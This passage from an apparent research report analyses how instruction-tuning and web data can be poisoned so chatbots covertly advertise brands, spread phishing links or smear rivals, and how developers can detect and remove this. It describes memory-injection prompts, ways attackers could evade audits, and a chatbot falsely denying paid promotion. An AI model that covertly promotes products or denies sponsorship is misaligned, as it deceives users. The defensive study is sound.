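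The motive is familiar from search-engine optimisation (SEO), in which companies adjust web pages so that search engines rank them higher. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who plants text where developers will collect it as training data, so that future models pass on chosen claims or recommendations to their users. The paper studies pre-training, but the same attacker would have reason to target instruction tuning.

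Companies often hire agencies for SEO, and an agency could sell chatbot mentions in the same way. If the client paid per mention, the agency would want as many as possible and have little reason to care about tone. Even the poisoned model's remark that McDonald's "is a terrible fast food chain" would count towards the fee. This business is hypothetical, but it would suit the broad attack, which produces many mentions of mixed quality.

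A fraudster would want people to follow a link. The earlier experiments with a YouTube link and a phishing link show that a poisoned model can reproduce an address exactly. A few victims might make the attack worthwhile, and the fraudster has no reputation to protect. But the fraudster has to choose the address when writing the poisoned examples, then keep it working until the developer releases the model, perhaps months later. Once someone reports the site, browsers can block it.

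A company might prefer to smear a competitor rather than promote itself, since a smear doesn't name the company that benefits. In Yan and colleagues' experiment with Alpaca, 520 poisoned examples made most of the model's answers about OpenAI negative.

### How people react to adverts inside answers

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested how such mentions affect readers. They recruited 179 people in the United States to use a chatbot for about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter. The participants believed the study was about the chatbot's personality. Some saw no adverts, some saw adverts woven into the answers, and some saw the same kind of adverts with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner. Each version ran on either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o.

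The researchers produced these adverts through instructions in the prompt, not by poisoning training data. Their system picked a product at random from ten that suited the topic, then told the model to work it subtly into the answer. In a sample of 1,000 real ChatGPT conversations, the chosen product appeared in 433 of the responses. Study participants saw nearly eight adverts per conversation on average.

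Between 67% and 88% of people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as adverts. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn and assumed the chatbot had named them because they were popular and trustworthy. Even in the groups with labels, 49% missed the label, and only four people clicked on it. Tang and colleagues expect people to have more trouble identifying adverts when a chatbot shows fewer of them, so a poisoned model that advertised less often would probably be even harder to catch.

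People who saw unlabelled adverts in GPT-4o's answers rated the chatbot as more credible and more helpful than people who saw none. The researchers suggest that some of them mistook the product links for references. Ratings were lower when the adverts were labelled. GPT-3.5 was worse at promoting products, and the participants who noticed products in its unlabelled answers felt more negative about them than any other group did. An advertiser therefore needs a model that can fit the product to the conversation. A small poisoned model that recommends "Gibble Lens" after a true-or-false question may hurt the brand more than it helps.

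The study provides less evidence about what people went on to choose. Twenty-seven participants asked the chatbot about advertised products, but only seven clicked on any link. The researchers otherwise relied on participants' accounts of their own reactions. For example, 21 participants said they would act on the chatbot's suggestions, but that count includes people who saw no adverts, and one of the suggestions was tips for baking bread. The groups were also small, at about 30 people each, and the group sizes printed in the preprint add up to 176 instead of 179. The study did not track purchases, so its data can't be used to estimate the monetary value of a product mention.

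Some of the adverts backfired. Thirty-four people found them inconvenient in writing tasks, and one got an advert for the design service Canva in the middle of a cover letter. Another asked the chatbot whether someone was paying it to advertise, and felt deceived when it said no. A poisoned model would presumably also deny being paid, because its training examples include the adverts but not who arranged them.

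### A worked example

Advertising in a chatbot has had a market price since February 2026. OpenAI initially charged about $60 to show an advert 1,000 times, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly launches ChatGPT ads at premium TV prices*. Nine weeks after the launch, Digiday's *‘Everything is coming down’* reported that some advertisers were paying as little as $25.

If a chatbot gives N answers a day, names the brand in a share m of them, and a comparable advert costs c dollars per 1,000 impressions, the mentions would cost an honest advertiser

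V = N · m · c / 1,000

dollars a day. The table applies this to four imagined cases. The mention rates of 0.1% and 0.5% come from the McDonald's experiment with 520 to 2,600 poisoned examples. The third case assumes that 1% of requests are for summaries of product reviews and that the model advertises in 69.4% of those, as one of the Gibble models did. The traffic figures are assumptions. The lowest price is the average for TikTok that Digiday gives for comparison.

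| Imagined case | Answers per day | Mention rate | Mentions per day | Value at $3.02 | Value at $25 | Value at $60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large chatbot, few mentions | 10 million | 0.1% | 10,000 | $30 | $250 | $600 |
| Large chatbot, more mentions | 10 million | 0.5% | 50,000 | $151 | $1,250 | $3,000 |
| Large chatbot, review summaries only | 10 million | 0.694% | 69,400 | $210 | $1,735 | $4,164 |
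| One company's assistant | 50,000 | 0.5% | 250 | $0.76 | $6.25 | $15 |

At $25, the second case comes to about $456,000 a year, which would interest many companies, while the last comes to less than $2,300, which would barely cover the bribe. The attack would therefore be profitable mainly on large chatbots, whose developers probably have the most tuning data and the most people checking it. A larger dataset would also need more poisoned examples if the mention rate depends on the share of examples that are poisoned, as seems likely for an attack without a trigger.

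The market price is only a rough guide to what a poisoned mention is worth. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's adverts appear below the answer, whereas a poisoned mention appears inside it and looks like the chatbot's own advice. Digiday attributes part of ChatGPT's appeal to the sense that nobody has paid for its product recommendations, and an advertiser might pay extra to benefit from that trust. But a buyer of official adverts chooses the wording and can stop the campaign, while many of the poisoned mentions would be irrelevant or unflattering. A passing reference to McDonald's in an explanation of data storage is probably worth closer to the TikTok price, or perhaps less.

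Even the official adverts may be worth less than they cost. OpenAI announced in August that its advertising business had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, but MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that agencies had complained days earlier that they saw no results from the adverts.

For a fraudster's link, clicks are a better measure than mentions. Osmundson (2026), in *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads, Advertisers Still Don’t Know*, reports that advertisers were paying $3 to $22 per click. Participants in the Tang study typically sent about 20 queries each. If the seven who followed links each did so once, there was about one click per 500 answers. At that rate, 50,000 poisoned answers a day, each with a link, would bring 100 clicks, worth $300 to $2,200. The rate per link may have been higher, because not every answer in the study contained one. A fraudster who steals from visitors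 could also make more from each click than an advertiser would pay for it.

### Companies that write to the assistant's memory

A security team at Microsoft (2026) found the best evidence that businesses will secretly manipulate chatbots. Over 60 days, the team examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts designed to plant a recommendation. The prompts came from 31 companies in industries including finance, health, legal services and software.

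Most of the prompts were attached to buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the reader's AI assistant with a request, written in advance by the website's owner, to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant keeps memories between conversations and follows the instruction, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten about the button. Some prompts tried to store whole paragraphs of marketing copy, including a list of product features.

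Every case Microsoft found involved a real business, including one that sold security products. The companies needed little skill, because free software provides the buttons ready-made. Its makers advertise it as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs", so the companies, or whoever built their websites, evidently see the practice as an extension of search marketing.

Microsoft counted attempts and gives no success rate. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The count covers only links in email traffic, so the practice may be more common than the count indicates. Microsoft also sells the security tools it recommends for finding these links, so it has some interest in presenting the problem as serious.

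Unlike poisoned instruction tuning, these prompts affect only the user who clicked the button, and that user can undo the change by deleting the stored entry.

### Companies that seed the web

Other marketers try to influence the text that chatbots find online. Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?* describes how companies publish more on Reddit and YouTube and redesign their websites, hoping that AI systems will pick up the material. The head of one SEO agency told Digiday that a company could also fund forum posts, reviews and comparison pages that make a rival brand look worse.

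The people Digiday interviewed disagree about how well this works. Jordan Parkes, who runs a research company, warned that competitors "can definitely trash your reputation". Charlie Terry, who founded a marketing agency, thinks it is much harder than people assume, at least against an established brand, because models combine information from many websites, reviews and news reports. Both sell services in this market, and neither provided measurements. Digiday describes what a rival could do but names no company that has done it.

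False claims about an unknown brand have less existing information to compete with. Marketplace, an American public-radio programme, reported that a researcher invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. The programme presented this as a way to manipulate chatbots that search the web. Such a chatbot picks up the false information when it looks up an answer, so removing the web page should end the effect.

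Seeded text can also end up in a model's pre-training data. Graf and colleagues estimated how often this would happen if an attacker automatically posted comments on other people's websites. They simulated the attack by replacing existing comments with their own on 181,857 archived pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on. They then applied the tools that the makers of Olmo, an open language model, use to clean their training data.

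Three things have to go right for the attacker. The page must have comments, the comment must survive when software extracts the text, and the page must pass the filters for language and quality:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of attempts on randomly chosen pages would therefore succeed. An attacker who posted only on pages with comments would succeed about 4% of the time (0.719 × 0.055). Ordinary web adverts fared worse than comments because Common Crawl saves a page before the adverts load, so their text never enters the archive.

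Graf and colleagues point out that 250 poisoned documents were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments, which at this success rate would take attempts on fewer than 200,000 pages. But those experiments used a trigger phrase, and shifting a preference between brands on ordinary questions may take far more documents. The smallest dose Graf and colleagues tested was 0.001% of the training tokens, or about 520,000 of the roughly 52 billion tokens used to train their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters. At roughly 50 tokens per comment, the attacker would need about 10,000 comments in the final dataset. That would mean attempts on about eight million random pages, or about 260,000 comments on pages with a comment section.

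The researchers also tested whether the text would change a model's preferences. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that favoured one company in each of three pairs, such as Citroën over Renault. A score of 50% means no preference, and 100% means that the model always assigns a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's choice. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model scored 71.5%, compared with 52.5% for one trained on clean data.

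Most of this preference disappeared after clean instruction tuning. The largest model then scored 54.0% and its clean counterpart 51.3%, a gap of one or two questions if the 60 test questions count equally. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Planted text is harder to filter out when it has no labels marking it as a question and answer, but the largest model kept none of the effect from such text.

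This result is less favourable to the attacker than the earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that planted product preferences survived both supervised and preference tuning in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues took their three pairs from that study, so the choice of companies probably doesn't explain the difference. The two teams used different training data, tuning data and model designs, and no experiment has yet separated the effects of these.

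If the newer result holds for larger models, seeding the web is a poor way to change what a chatbot has learned about a brand, although it may still influence a chatbot that searches the web. In that case, an attacker would also have a reason to target the instruction-tuning data, because tuning on clean data removed most of the preference.

### No documented case

Neither the papers discussed here nor the reporting on chatbot manipulation documents a real company, agency or fraudster planting adverts in a developer's instruction-tuning data. The companies Microsoft described wrote to the memories that chatbots keep about users, and the marketers in Digiday's account put text on the web. Graf and colleagues simulated an attack on pre-training, and the experiments with McDonald's, Gibble and NordVPN were also simulations.

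However, a successful attack could well go unreported. The poisoned answers look like ordinary ones, and most developers of commercial chatbots keep their tuning data private. If a chatbot often named a certain VPN, outsiders could not easily tell whether someone had planted the preference or it came from many favourable reviews in the training data. Tang and colleagues found that participants couldn't tell whether a product appeared because of the training data or because someone had paid, and they raise the same difficulty for auditors.

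The memory prompts are easy to spot because the link itself contains the instruction, which a search for "remember" can find. AutoPoison deletes the corresponding instruction from the training example. The lack of known cases is therefore some evidence that the attack is rare, but weaker evidence than it would be if the attack left such obvious traces.

### Why an advertiser might not bother

Most companies have easier options, such as installing the memory buttons as a website plugin or openly buying adverts from OpenAI. The minimum spend fell from $250,000 to $50,000 in the first nine weeks, according to Digiday. By October, OpenAI was selling adverts by auction and using a language model to work out what a user wants over several turns of conversation (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). A poisoned model would give a company far less control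 over who sees its advert.

However, poisoning would let a brand appear as the chatbot's own recommendation, which open advertising doesn't offer. OpenAI has promised to keep adverts out of ChatGPT's answers, according to The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads*. Brands therefore can't buy such recommendations from OpenAI, so some demand for covert methods will remain.

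The attacker also pays before knowing whether the examples will survive the developer's checks, whether the model will learn from them, and how long the developer will keep that model in service. If the 50,000 daily mentions in the worked example lasted 180 days, they would be worth $225,000 at $25 per 1,000. With a 5% chance of success, their expected value would be only $11,250. The 5% is an invented figure, and an attacker would have no good way to estimate the real one. After the release, though, the attacker could ask the model a few thousand questions and count the mentions.

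A brand name also points to whoever benefits from the attack. If a model suddenly started recommending one brand of printer, investigators would suspect its maker first. The companies in Microsoft's study were apparently willing to take a similar risk, since their prompts contained their own names. But a company can pass off a button on its own website as aggressive marketing more easily than a bribe to a data contractor. The name also wouldn't prove that the company was responsible, because an overeager agency might have acted without its client's knowledge, or a rival might have planted the adverts to embarrass the company.

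The law gives established companies another reason for caution. The US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices, and the commission expects people to disclose when a company pays them to recommend its products. A company that secretly paid to have a chatbot recommend it would have trouble defending itself under this law. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans paid promotion disguised as editorial content, but a chatbot's answer may not count as editorial content. Under either law, a regulator would have to show that the company arranged the poisoning.

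Tang and colleagues want the US Federal Trade Commission to extend its guidelines to adverts in chatbots and to forbid paid promotion that steers users through subtle suggestions. Stricter rules would mainly deter companies with reputations and assets to protect, because a fraudster who plants a phishing link is already breaking the law and does not expect to be caught.

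## How can a developer detect and remove the promotion?

A developer who suspects planted adverts can search the tuning data before training or test the finished model. Filters that score how well an answer reads miss the better-written adverts, and the poisoning hardly changes standard benchmark scores. Counting brand and product names in the data and comparing the model with a clean one look more promising, though a careful attacker can evade both.

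### Filters that judge the writing

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a reply of n tokens, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log f(rᵢ | p, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁) )

Instruction tuning minimises the same sum. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Garbled text has high perplexity, so a developer might delete the answers with the highest perplexity.

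In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu and colleagues used Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot, to measure the perplexity (how unpredictable the text is to the model) of the 5,200 answers in their pool. The average was 3.90 for the original answers, 4.86 for the AutoPoison answers, which an oracle model wrote, and 7.38 for the hand-crafted ones. A perplexity filter might therefore catch hand-crafted adverts, which insert "at McDonald's" at random, but AutoPoison adverts score close to ordinary answers. The researchers left building filters to future work, and these averages aren't enough to calculate how many adverts a given cut-off would remove.

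Perplexity is averaged over the whole answer, which helps the attacker because one surprising brand name barely changes it. For example, adding a brand name that the scoring model gave a 1 in 100,000 chance would raise the perplexity of a 100-token answer from 3.90 to only about 4.3. Looking for single surprising tokens would not help much, because ordinary answers also contain many surprising names.

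The Gibble adverts were even harder to catch with a perplexity filter. Chaudhari and colleagues report an average perplexity of 7.8 for them and 14.1 for the clean examples in the training set, so a filter that removes high-perplexity text would have deleted clean answers first. However, the test favoured the attacker because Gemma2-27B both wrote the adverts and measured their perplexity, and a model usually assigns low perplexity to its own text. The adverts also came from different tasks than the clean examples, which may account for part of the gap.

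Chaudhari and colleagues then ran three detectors of harmful language on the adverts and on clean answers to the same questions. A toxicity classifier gave both sets 0%. A measure of hurtful sentence completions gave 0.008 for the adverts and 0.006 for the clean answers. The third detector, which rates the attitude a text expresses towards groups of people, classed 61.4% of the clean answers as negative but only 32.9% of the adverts. A recommendation for a spreadsheet program contains no harmful language, so these detectors could not identify the adverts. A developer who deleted the negative answers would have removed more clean answers than adverts.

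Qwen2-32B, a general language model, scored each pair for bias from 1 to 10, without instructions on what kind of bias to look for. Its scores for the adverts were low and looked just like its scores for answers to five clean tasks. But the attacker had already revised the adverts with feedback from Qwen2-14B, a smaller model from the same family, so a model from another company might have done somewhat better.

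A filter could instead look for answers that fit their questions badly, the weakness Yan and colleagues identified in poisoned pairs. Measurements by Shu and colleagues give this idea some support. For closeness in meaning to the instruction, the AutoPoison answers scored 0.51, against 0.58 for the hand-crafted ones and 0.62 for the originals. On this measure the fluent AutoPoison adverts stand out more than the clumsy hand-crafted ones, presumably because the oracle rewrote the whole answer around a restaurant.

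Grades from a language model don't seem to separate the adverts from clean answers well. Shu and colleagues had two models grade answers to questions from MT-Bench, a test of chatbots. GPT-4 gave the clean answers an average of 8.07 out of 10 and the adverts 7.95, with standard deviations of about 3. GPT-3.5-turbo separated them slightly more, at 8.93 and 8.29. A developer who deleted the answers with the lowest grades would delete many clean ones for each advert.

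Chaudhari and colleagues instead propose writing rules for each kind of task. For instance, a summary of a product review must not suggest other products, and a program may import only libraries from an approved list. A separate language model would check each example against the rules for that task and pass suspicious ones to a person. The researchers did not test the proposal. Such rules can forbid unrequested recommendations even if the developer doesn't know which brand the attacker has chosen, and the rule about reviews would cover all 25 Gibble summaries. Rules are harder to write for a request such as "give me three ideas for a fun dinner party", where a good answer may well name a business.

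### Counting names in the training data

A developer could also count how often each name appears in the answers, regardless of their quality. At a poison fraction of 1%, the McDonald's dataset has 520 answers that should name the chain. By comparison, a brand that appeared as often as Starbucks did in the clean *PoisonBench* answers would have about 12 mentions in a set of 52,000. Yan and colleagues found only seven instructions that mentioned Joe Biden, then the US president, in Alpaca's 52,000 training examples.

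Counting words separately for each task makes a small number of poisoned examples visible. The 25 Gibble adverts were the only review summaries in their dataset, and all contained "Gibble", which is not in any dictionary. A list of words that are frequent in one task and absent from the others would have "Gibble" near the top.

Counting how often each contributor's answers name a brand could show where the adverts came from. Suppose 100 people each write 520 of the 52,000 examples, and one of them writes all the McDonald's adverts and nothing else. Every answer from that person names McDonald's, while the others name it in at most one answer in a thousand. A program can count every name for every contributor in minutes, and a reviewer can then read 20 answers from each contributor whose counts look suspicious.

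These are calculations and do not include a detection rate. Chaudhari and colleagues did not try counting as a defence, although a later method for auditing finished models relies on a similar count. Counting would also fail in several foreseeable cases.

Poisoned examples are harder to spot when they promote a brand that clean answers already mention often. Ten extra mentions of Google in 52,000 answers would go unnoticed, and ten examples were enough to make a model recommend NordVPN, though in a dataset of only 1,000. Clean data also contains clusters of examples about the same topic or brand. Alpaca's training set has 131 questions about Python, and a company's customer-service records name that company on every page, so a reviewer would have to rule out many harmless clusters.

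An attacker can evade a count of names by varying the wording. Some of the Gibble experiments promoted meat dishes in general, and a count of names would not connect a suggestion of bacon with one of roast lamb. The attacker can also bribe several people. If 100 contributors share the 520 adverts, each writes about five, and a count by contributor shows nothing odd. The total is still 520, so this helps the attacker less than varying the wording does. A developer who counts names only in the answers will also miss adverts placed in written-out reasoning, as in *Thought-Transfer*.

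### Why benchmark scores reveal nothing

Developers routinely test new models on standard benchmarks, and poisoned models pass them. The table gives results from *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* for the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, trained on clean data and on data with 10% of the examples (5,200) poisoned.

| Benchmark | Clean model | McDonald's model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple-choice knowledge questions | 25.39% | 25.36% |
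| TruthfulQA, picking the one true answer | 25.2% | 26.3% |
| MT-Bench, graded by GPT-4 | 2.03 out of 10 | 2.14 out of 10 |
| MT-Bench, graded by GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.73 out of 10 | 3.72 out of 10 |

The MMLU row is weak evidence. Its questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%, and a model already at that level can't get much worse. *PoisonForge* offers a better test because its 12 models had 2 to 32 billion parameters and could answer many of the questions. Sun and colleagues compared each poisoned model with its original on MMLU and two other multiple-choice benchmarks. The scores moved by 1.0 percentage point on average and never by more than 3.4.

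Multiple-choice benchmarks don't detect the promotion because they record only which option the model prefers. MT-Bench collects free text, but its judges grade quality, so a good answer that also promotes a restaurant can still score well.

### How many questions does an audit need?

An audit for promotion has to let the model write freely and then search the text for names. If the model mentions the brand in a share p of its answers, the chance of seeing no mention in n unrelated questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants this to be at most 5%, which gives

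n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The table applies the exact formula to mention rates from the earlier experiments.

| Model and questions | Mention rate | Questions for a 95% chance of one mention |
|---|---|---|
| McDonald's, general questions, low estimate | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| McDonald's, general questions, high estimate | 0.5% | 598 |
| Gibble in many tasks, Qwen2-14B, unseen tasks | 1.6% | 186 |
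| Gibble in many tasks, Gemma2-9B, unseen tasks | 5.6% | 52 |
| Gibble in review summaries, Gemma2-9B, review summaries | 69.4% | 3 |
| Gibble in review summaries, Gemma2-9B, other tasks | 0% in 500 answers | Perhaps no number is enough |

The last two rows describe the same model. Three review summaries would probably reveal the promotion, while thousands of questions about history and cooking might not. An auditor should therefore test as many kinds of task as possible, with several questions for each. The questions should differ in more than wording, because the answers to 600 rewordings of one question would tend to either all contain the advert or all omit it.

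Clean models also mention McDonald's occasionally, so the auditor needs to put the same questions to the suspect model and to a reference model that has not seen the suspect data, such as the same model before tuning. Suppose the reference model mentions McDonald's in 0.1% of its answers and the poisoned model in 0.5%. On 600 questions, the poisoned model would average three mentions. If the auditor flagged any model with at least three, the test would miss the poisoned model 42% of the time and wrongly flag a clean one about 2% of the time. On 3,000 questions, the poisoned model would average 15 mentions and a clean one three. A threshold of eight would then catch the poisoned model 98% of the time and wrongly flag a clean one 1.2% of the time.

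That calculation assumes the auditor already suspects McDonald's. An auditor who doesn't know which brand is being promoted has to compare every name in the answers. If there were 10,000 names, each as common as McDonald's, a false-alarm rate of 1.2% would produce about 120 false alarms from a clean model. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the auditor would have to raise the alarm threshold to 14 mentions, and the audit would then catch the poisoned model only 64% of the time. Doubling the number of questions to 6,000 and setting the threshold at 21 mentions would bring the detection rate back to about 96%.

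Real audits would be easier than this in some ways and harder in others. Most names are much rarer than McDonald's, so they would cause fewer false alarms. An invented name is the easiest to catch, because the reference model never uses it. But the auditor has to estimate the clean rates from a limited number of answers, and honest tuning also changes which names a model tends to use. The audit takes little computing time. At the speed *Localize-and-Detect* reports for an 8-billion-parameter model, generating 6,000 answers of up to 512 tokens would take about two and a half hours on a single H100, a data-centre GPU, and the reference model would take about as long.

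### Comparing the model before and after tuning

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) automates this kind of comparison for an auditor who knows neither the planted content nor the task it affects. All three researchers also worked on *PoisonForge*, and they tested the method on similar models. They tuned 108 copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks, plus 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones (1.0%, 2.9% or 4.8% of the total). The poisoned examples made the models insert a name, place, animal or year into verses, stories or dialogue. None of the insertions was a brand, but an inserted place name such as "Guatemala" poses much the same problem as an inserted brand name.

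The method starts with a list of 141 kinds of task and up to 30 prompts for each. The base model (the model before tuning) writes up to 64 tokens in reply to each prompt. Both models then read this text, and at every position the auditor compares the probabilities they give to the next token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence

D = ½ KL(p_tuned ‖ m) + ½ KL(p_base ‖ m), with m = ½ (p_tuned + p_base)

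KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and D is zero when the two models agree completely. The three tasks with the highest average D go on to the second stage.

In that stage, both models write 90 answers for each of the three tasks. The auditor looks for phrases of one to six words that recur in the tuned model's answers and never appear in the base model's. If any such phrase appears in at least 60% of the tuned model's answers, the auditor reports poisoning, along with the task and the suspicious phrases.

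The complete method reported the right task for 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models. Many of the models it missed were only weakly poisoned. It caught 45 of the 53 Llama models that inserted the planted content in at least 60% of their answers. Among 30 clean models it raised one false alarm, because a model tuned on dialogue summaries had begun to write "make sure" often. In three rounds with 48 other clean models, it raised one, two and one false alarms. The true false-alarm rate may be a little higher, because the researchers had adjusted their rules after looking at false alarms on some of these clean models. However, the method flagged none of six clean models that they trained later.

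If only one model in 1,000 were poisoned, a false-alarm rate of 3% would mean investigating about 30 clean models to find it. But each alarm comes with the suspect phrase, and a person can dismiss a harmless one like "make sure" in seconds.

To measure how much the base model contributes, Sun and colleagues also gave the second stage the right task but dropped the comparison with the base model's answers. It flagged 107 of the 108 poisoned models, but also 28 of the 30 clean ones. Running the second stage on all 141 tasks raised the same problem as the 10,000 names. It took about 31 times as much computing, flagged 21 clean models and identified the right task for only 16 of the poisoned ones.

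The Gemma model that advertised Gibble in review summaries and the model that recommended NordVPN would both exceed the 60% threshold, at about 69%. The McDonald's models never reached 8%, so this audit would probably miss them. Lowering the threshold would catch more attacks, since 24 of the 55 weaker ones scored higher than any of 430 tests on clean models, but a threshold as low as 8% would produce too many false alarms. This method suits promotion concentrated in one task. Detecting promotion spread thinly over all subjects requires the longer count of names.

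The audit has other gaps. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list of 141, the audit classified 100 of the 108 models as clean. It missed two of three strong attacks that inserted "Birds" into poems, because the base model often puts birds in poems too. Promotion of a large coffee company might go undetected in answers about breakfast for the same reason. The audit also missed an earlier attack that rotated among five aliases for its target, because no single alias appeared often enough. But 12 further attempts to vary the words made the attacks weaker, and the audit caught the two that still worked.

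A larger tuning set makes the first stage less reliable. When Sun and colleagues retrained 12 of the poisoned models with 40 or 100 clean tasks instead of 20, the number of correct reports fell from eight to at most two, because training on the clean tasks had changed the models' behaviour on so many other tasks. Passing ten tasks to the second stage instead of three brought the number back to eight, but required 3.3 times as much answer generation. A commercial developer's data covers far more than 100 kinds of task, so the first stage would have to pass on even more tasks.

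It is not known whether the Gibble adverts depended on the standard sentence that opened every review task. When Sun and colleagues rewrote their own instructions so that no four words in a row matched the originals, the median share of answers with the planted content fell from 59% to 47%. In their tests, then, the behaviour depended partly on the wording but mostly survived a change of it. An auditor who has the tuning data should use its exact instructions, since they bring out the adverts more often.

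Developers' access to the internals of their own models didn't help much here. Comparing the two models' internal activations put the poisoned task among the top three for 25 or 29 of the 108 models, depending on which activations the researchers used, while comparing token probabilities did so for 73. Activations worked for all 108 when the auditor also had clean tuned models to compare with, but a developer who had those would hardly need the audit. The probabilities of the five most likely tokens worked as well as the full distribution, so an outsider can run the probability test through a paid interface that reveals them, provided the base model is available too.

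Tools for finding backdoors are poor at detecting this kind of poisoning. Sun and colleagues tested 18 of their poisoned models with a tool that tries to reconstruct a secret trigger phrase. These models had no trigger to reconstruct, and the tool flagged none of them. Their median score was slightly lower than that of eight clean models. However, the text the tool extracted from each poisoned model contained fragments of the planted content, so someone checking it for adverts might have noticed them.

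### From the brand back to the examples

Once an audit has produced a name, the developer can search the tuning data for it, and for "Gibble" that would settle the matter. A search is less use when the adverts vary their wording or when thousands of honest answers contain the name. The developer can then estimate each example's influence, meaning how much it contributed to the behaviour in question. One training step on example z′, with learning rate η, lowers the loss on a test answer z by about

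η ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest as the weights change. If z is an answer that promotes the brand, the examples with the largest values did most to make it likely.

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) tested such influence estimates in *f-INE*, using poison from Yan and colleagues' experiments. They added 50 examples that subtly disparaged Joe Biden to LIMA, a tuning set of about 1,000 examples, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the result. They then ranked all the examples by their influence on ten multiple-choice questions about him. LESS, an established method that averages gradient similarity over the course of training, placed 44% of the poisoned examples in the top fifth of the ranking, compared with the 20% expected from a random ranking. Their own method, which compares the whole range of similarities with and without each example,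 placed more than 60% there.

A reviewer would therefore have to read about 210 examples to find 30 of the 50 poisoned ones. The method can pick out examples that look innocent. It ranked a story about Biden's childhood that ended with doubts about his sincerity in the top tenth, while LESS gave the same story a score of almost zero. But deleting the whole top fifth would remove many good examples and leave up to 20 poisoned ones, and in *PoisonForge* ten were enough to change a model's behaviour.

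The test questions also named the target, so influence estimates help only after someone has worked out what the model is promoting. The estimates also take a lot of computation. Panda and colleagues used gradients from 100 points during training, so the developer must save the model repeatedly and compute a gradient for every example at each point. They studied opinions about a politician, and adverts that appear in 0.5% of answers on many subjects might be harder to trace.

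### Removing the promotion

The most reliable repair is to delete the poisoned examples, go back to the version of the model saved before the poisoned tuning, and tune again. The clean models in the Gibble experiments never advertised, so retraining should work if the developer has found all the poisoned examples. Retraining a small model also takes little compute. One *PoisonForge* run took about 30 minutes on a single H100. A developer with a large model and several later training stages would have to repeat all of those stages and retrain any student model trained on the poisoned model's answers.

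If the data may still contain some poison, the developer can weaken its effect by changing the settings of the new training run. In *PoisonForge*, Sun and colleagues tested a one-line change that computes the loss on the instruction as well as the reply, so that the planted words make up a smaller share of the training signal. The average rate at which planted content appeared across three models fell from 38.6% to 17.7%, so much of the promotion remained.

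Tuning all the weights instead of a LoRA add-on lowered the rate further, from 43.1% to 4.7%, with little difference in benchmark scores. Full tuning is not a reliable safeguard, though. The LoRA runs used a learning rate ten times as high, which may explain much of the gap. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun and colleagues tuned all the weights of 72 poisoned models, and 16 of them inserted the planted content in at least 60% of their answers. All 16 were trained at the higher of two learning rates. The Gemma model that learned to give out a phishing link was also fully tuned.

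A developer who can't return to a clean model may try to train the promotion out. Further tuning on clean data made the McDonald's adverts rarer but didn't eliminate them. By the earlier reasoning, it should work best when the clean examples cover the promoted subject. Yan and colleagues tested a related idea by mixing clean and poisoned examples about the same topic in one tuning set. They conclude that broad coverage is a potential defence, but that it suits programming better than politics, since nobody can supply balanced examples on every controversial subject in advance. Once an audit has identified the brand, the developer only needs good, advert-free answers to the kinds of question that triggered the promotion.

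Some methods aim to make a model forget a backdoor without knowing what it is. *Instructions as Backdoors* (2023) compared several defences against poisoned instructions that served as triggers. Only SEAM worked, and it damaged the model's ordinary performance so much that the researchers considered it impractical. The attack targeted simple classification, so the result is only a rough guide to defending against adverts in free text. Sun and colleagues cite newer methods for cleaning a poisoned model or detecting backdoors while it is answering, but did not test them.

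A developer could also use the audit's reference model to block the promotion while the tuned model is answering. Whenever the tuned model gave a token a far higher probability than the reference model did, the system would use the reference model's choice instead, so "Gibble" would seldom appear. This would require running a second model for every answer. It would also undo some of what the developer wanted the tuning to teach, since legitimate tuning raises the probability of some tokens just as sharply.

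Blocking the promoted name or link is easier and works well for an invented company or a phishing link, because an honest answer would never have to include either. But blocking "McDonald's" would damage answers about fast food, franchising and the Big Mac index, and it would miss adverts that avoid the name.

After any repair, the developer has to repeat the audit on the version that users will get, because a compressed model can promote the brand even when the full-precision model doesn't. User complaints can't replace the audit, because many people don't recognise such mentions as adverts. If 3,000 varied questions produce no mention of the brand, the developer can be 95% confident that it appears in fewer than about 0.1% of answers to questions of that kind.
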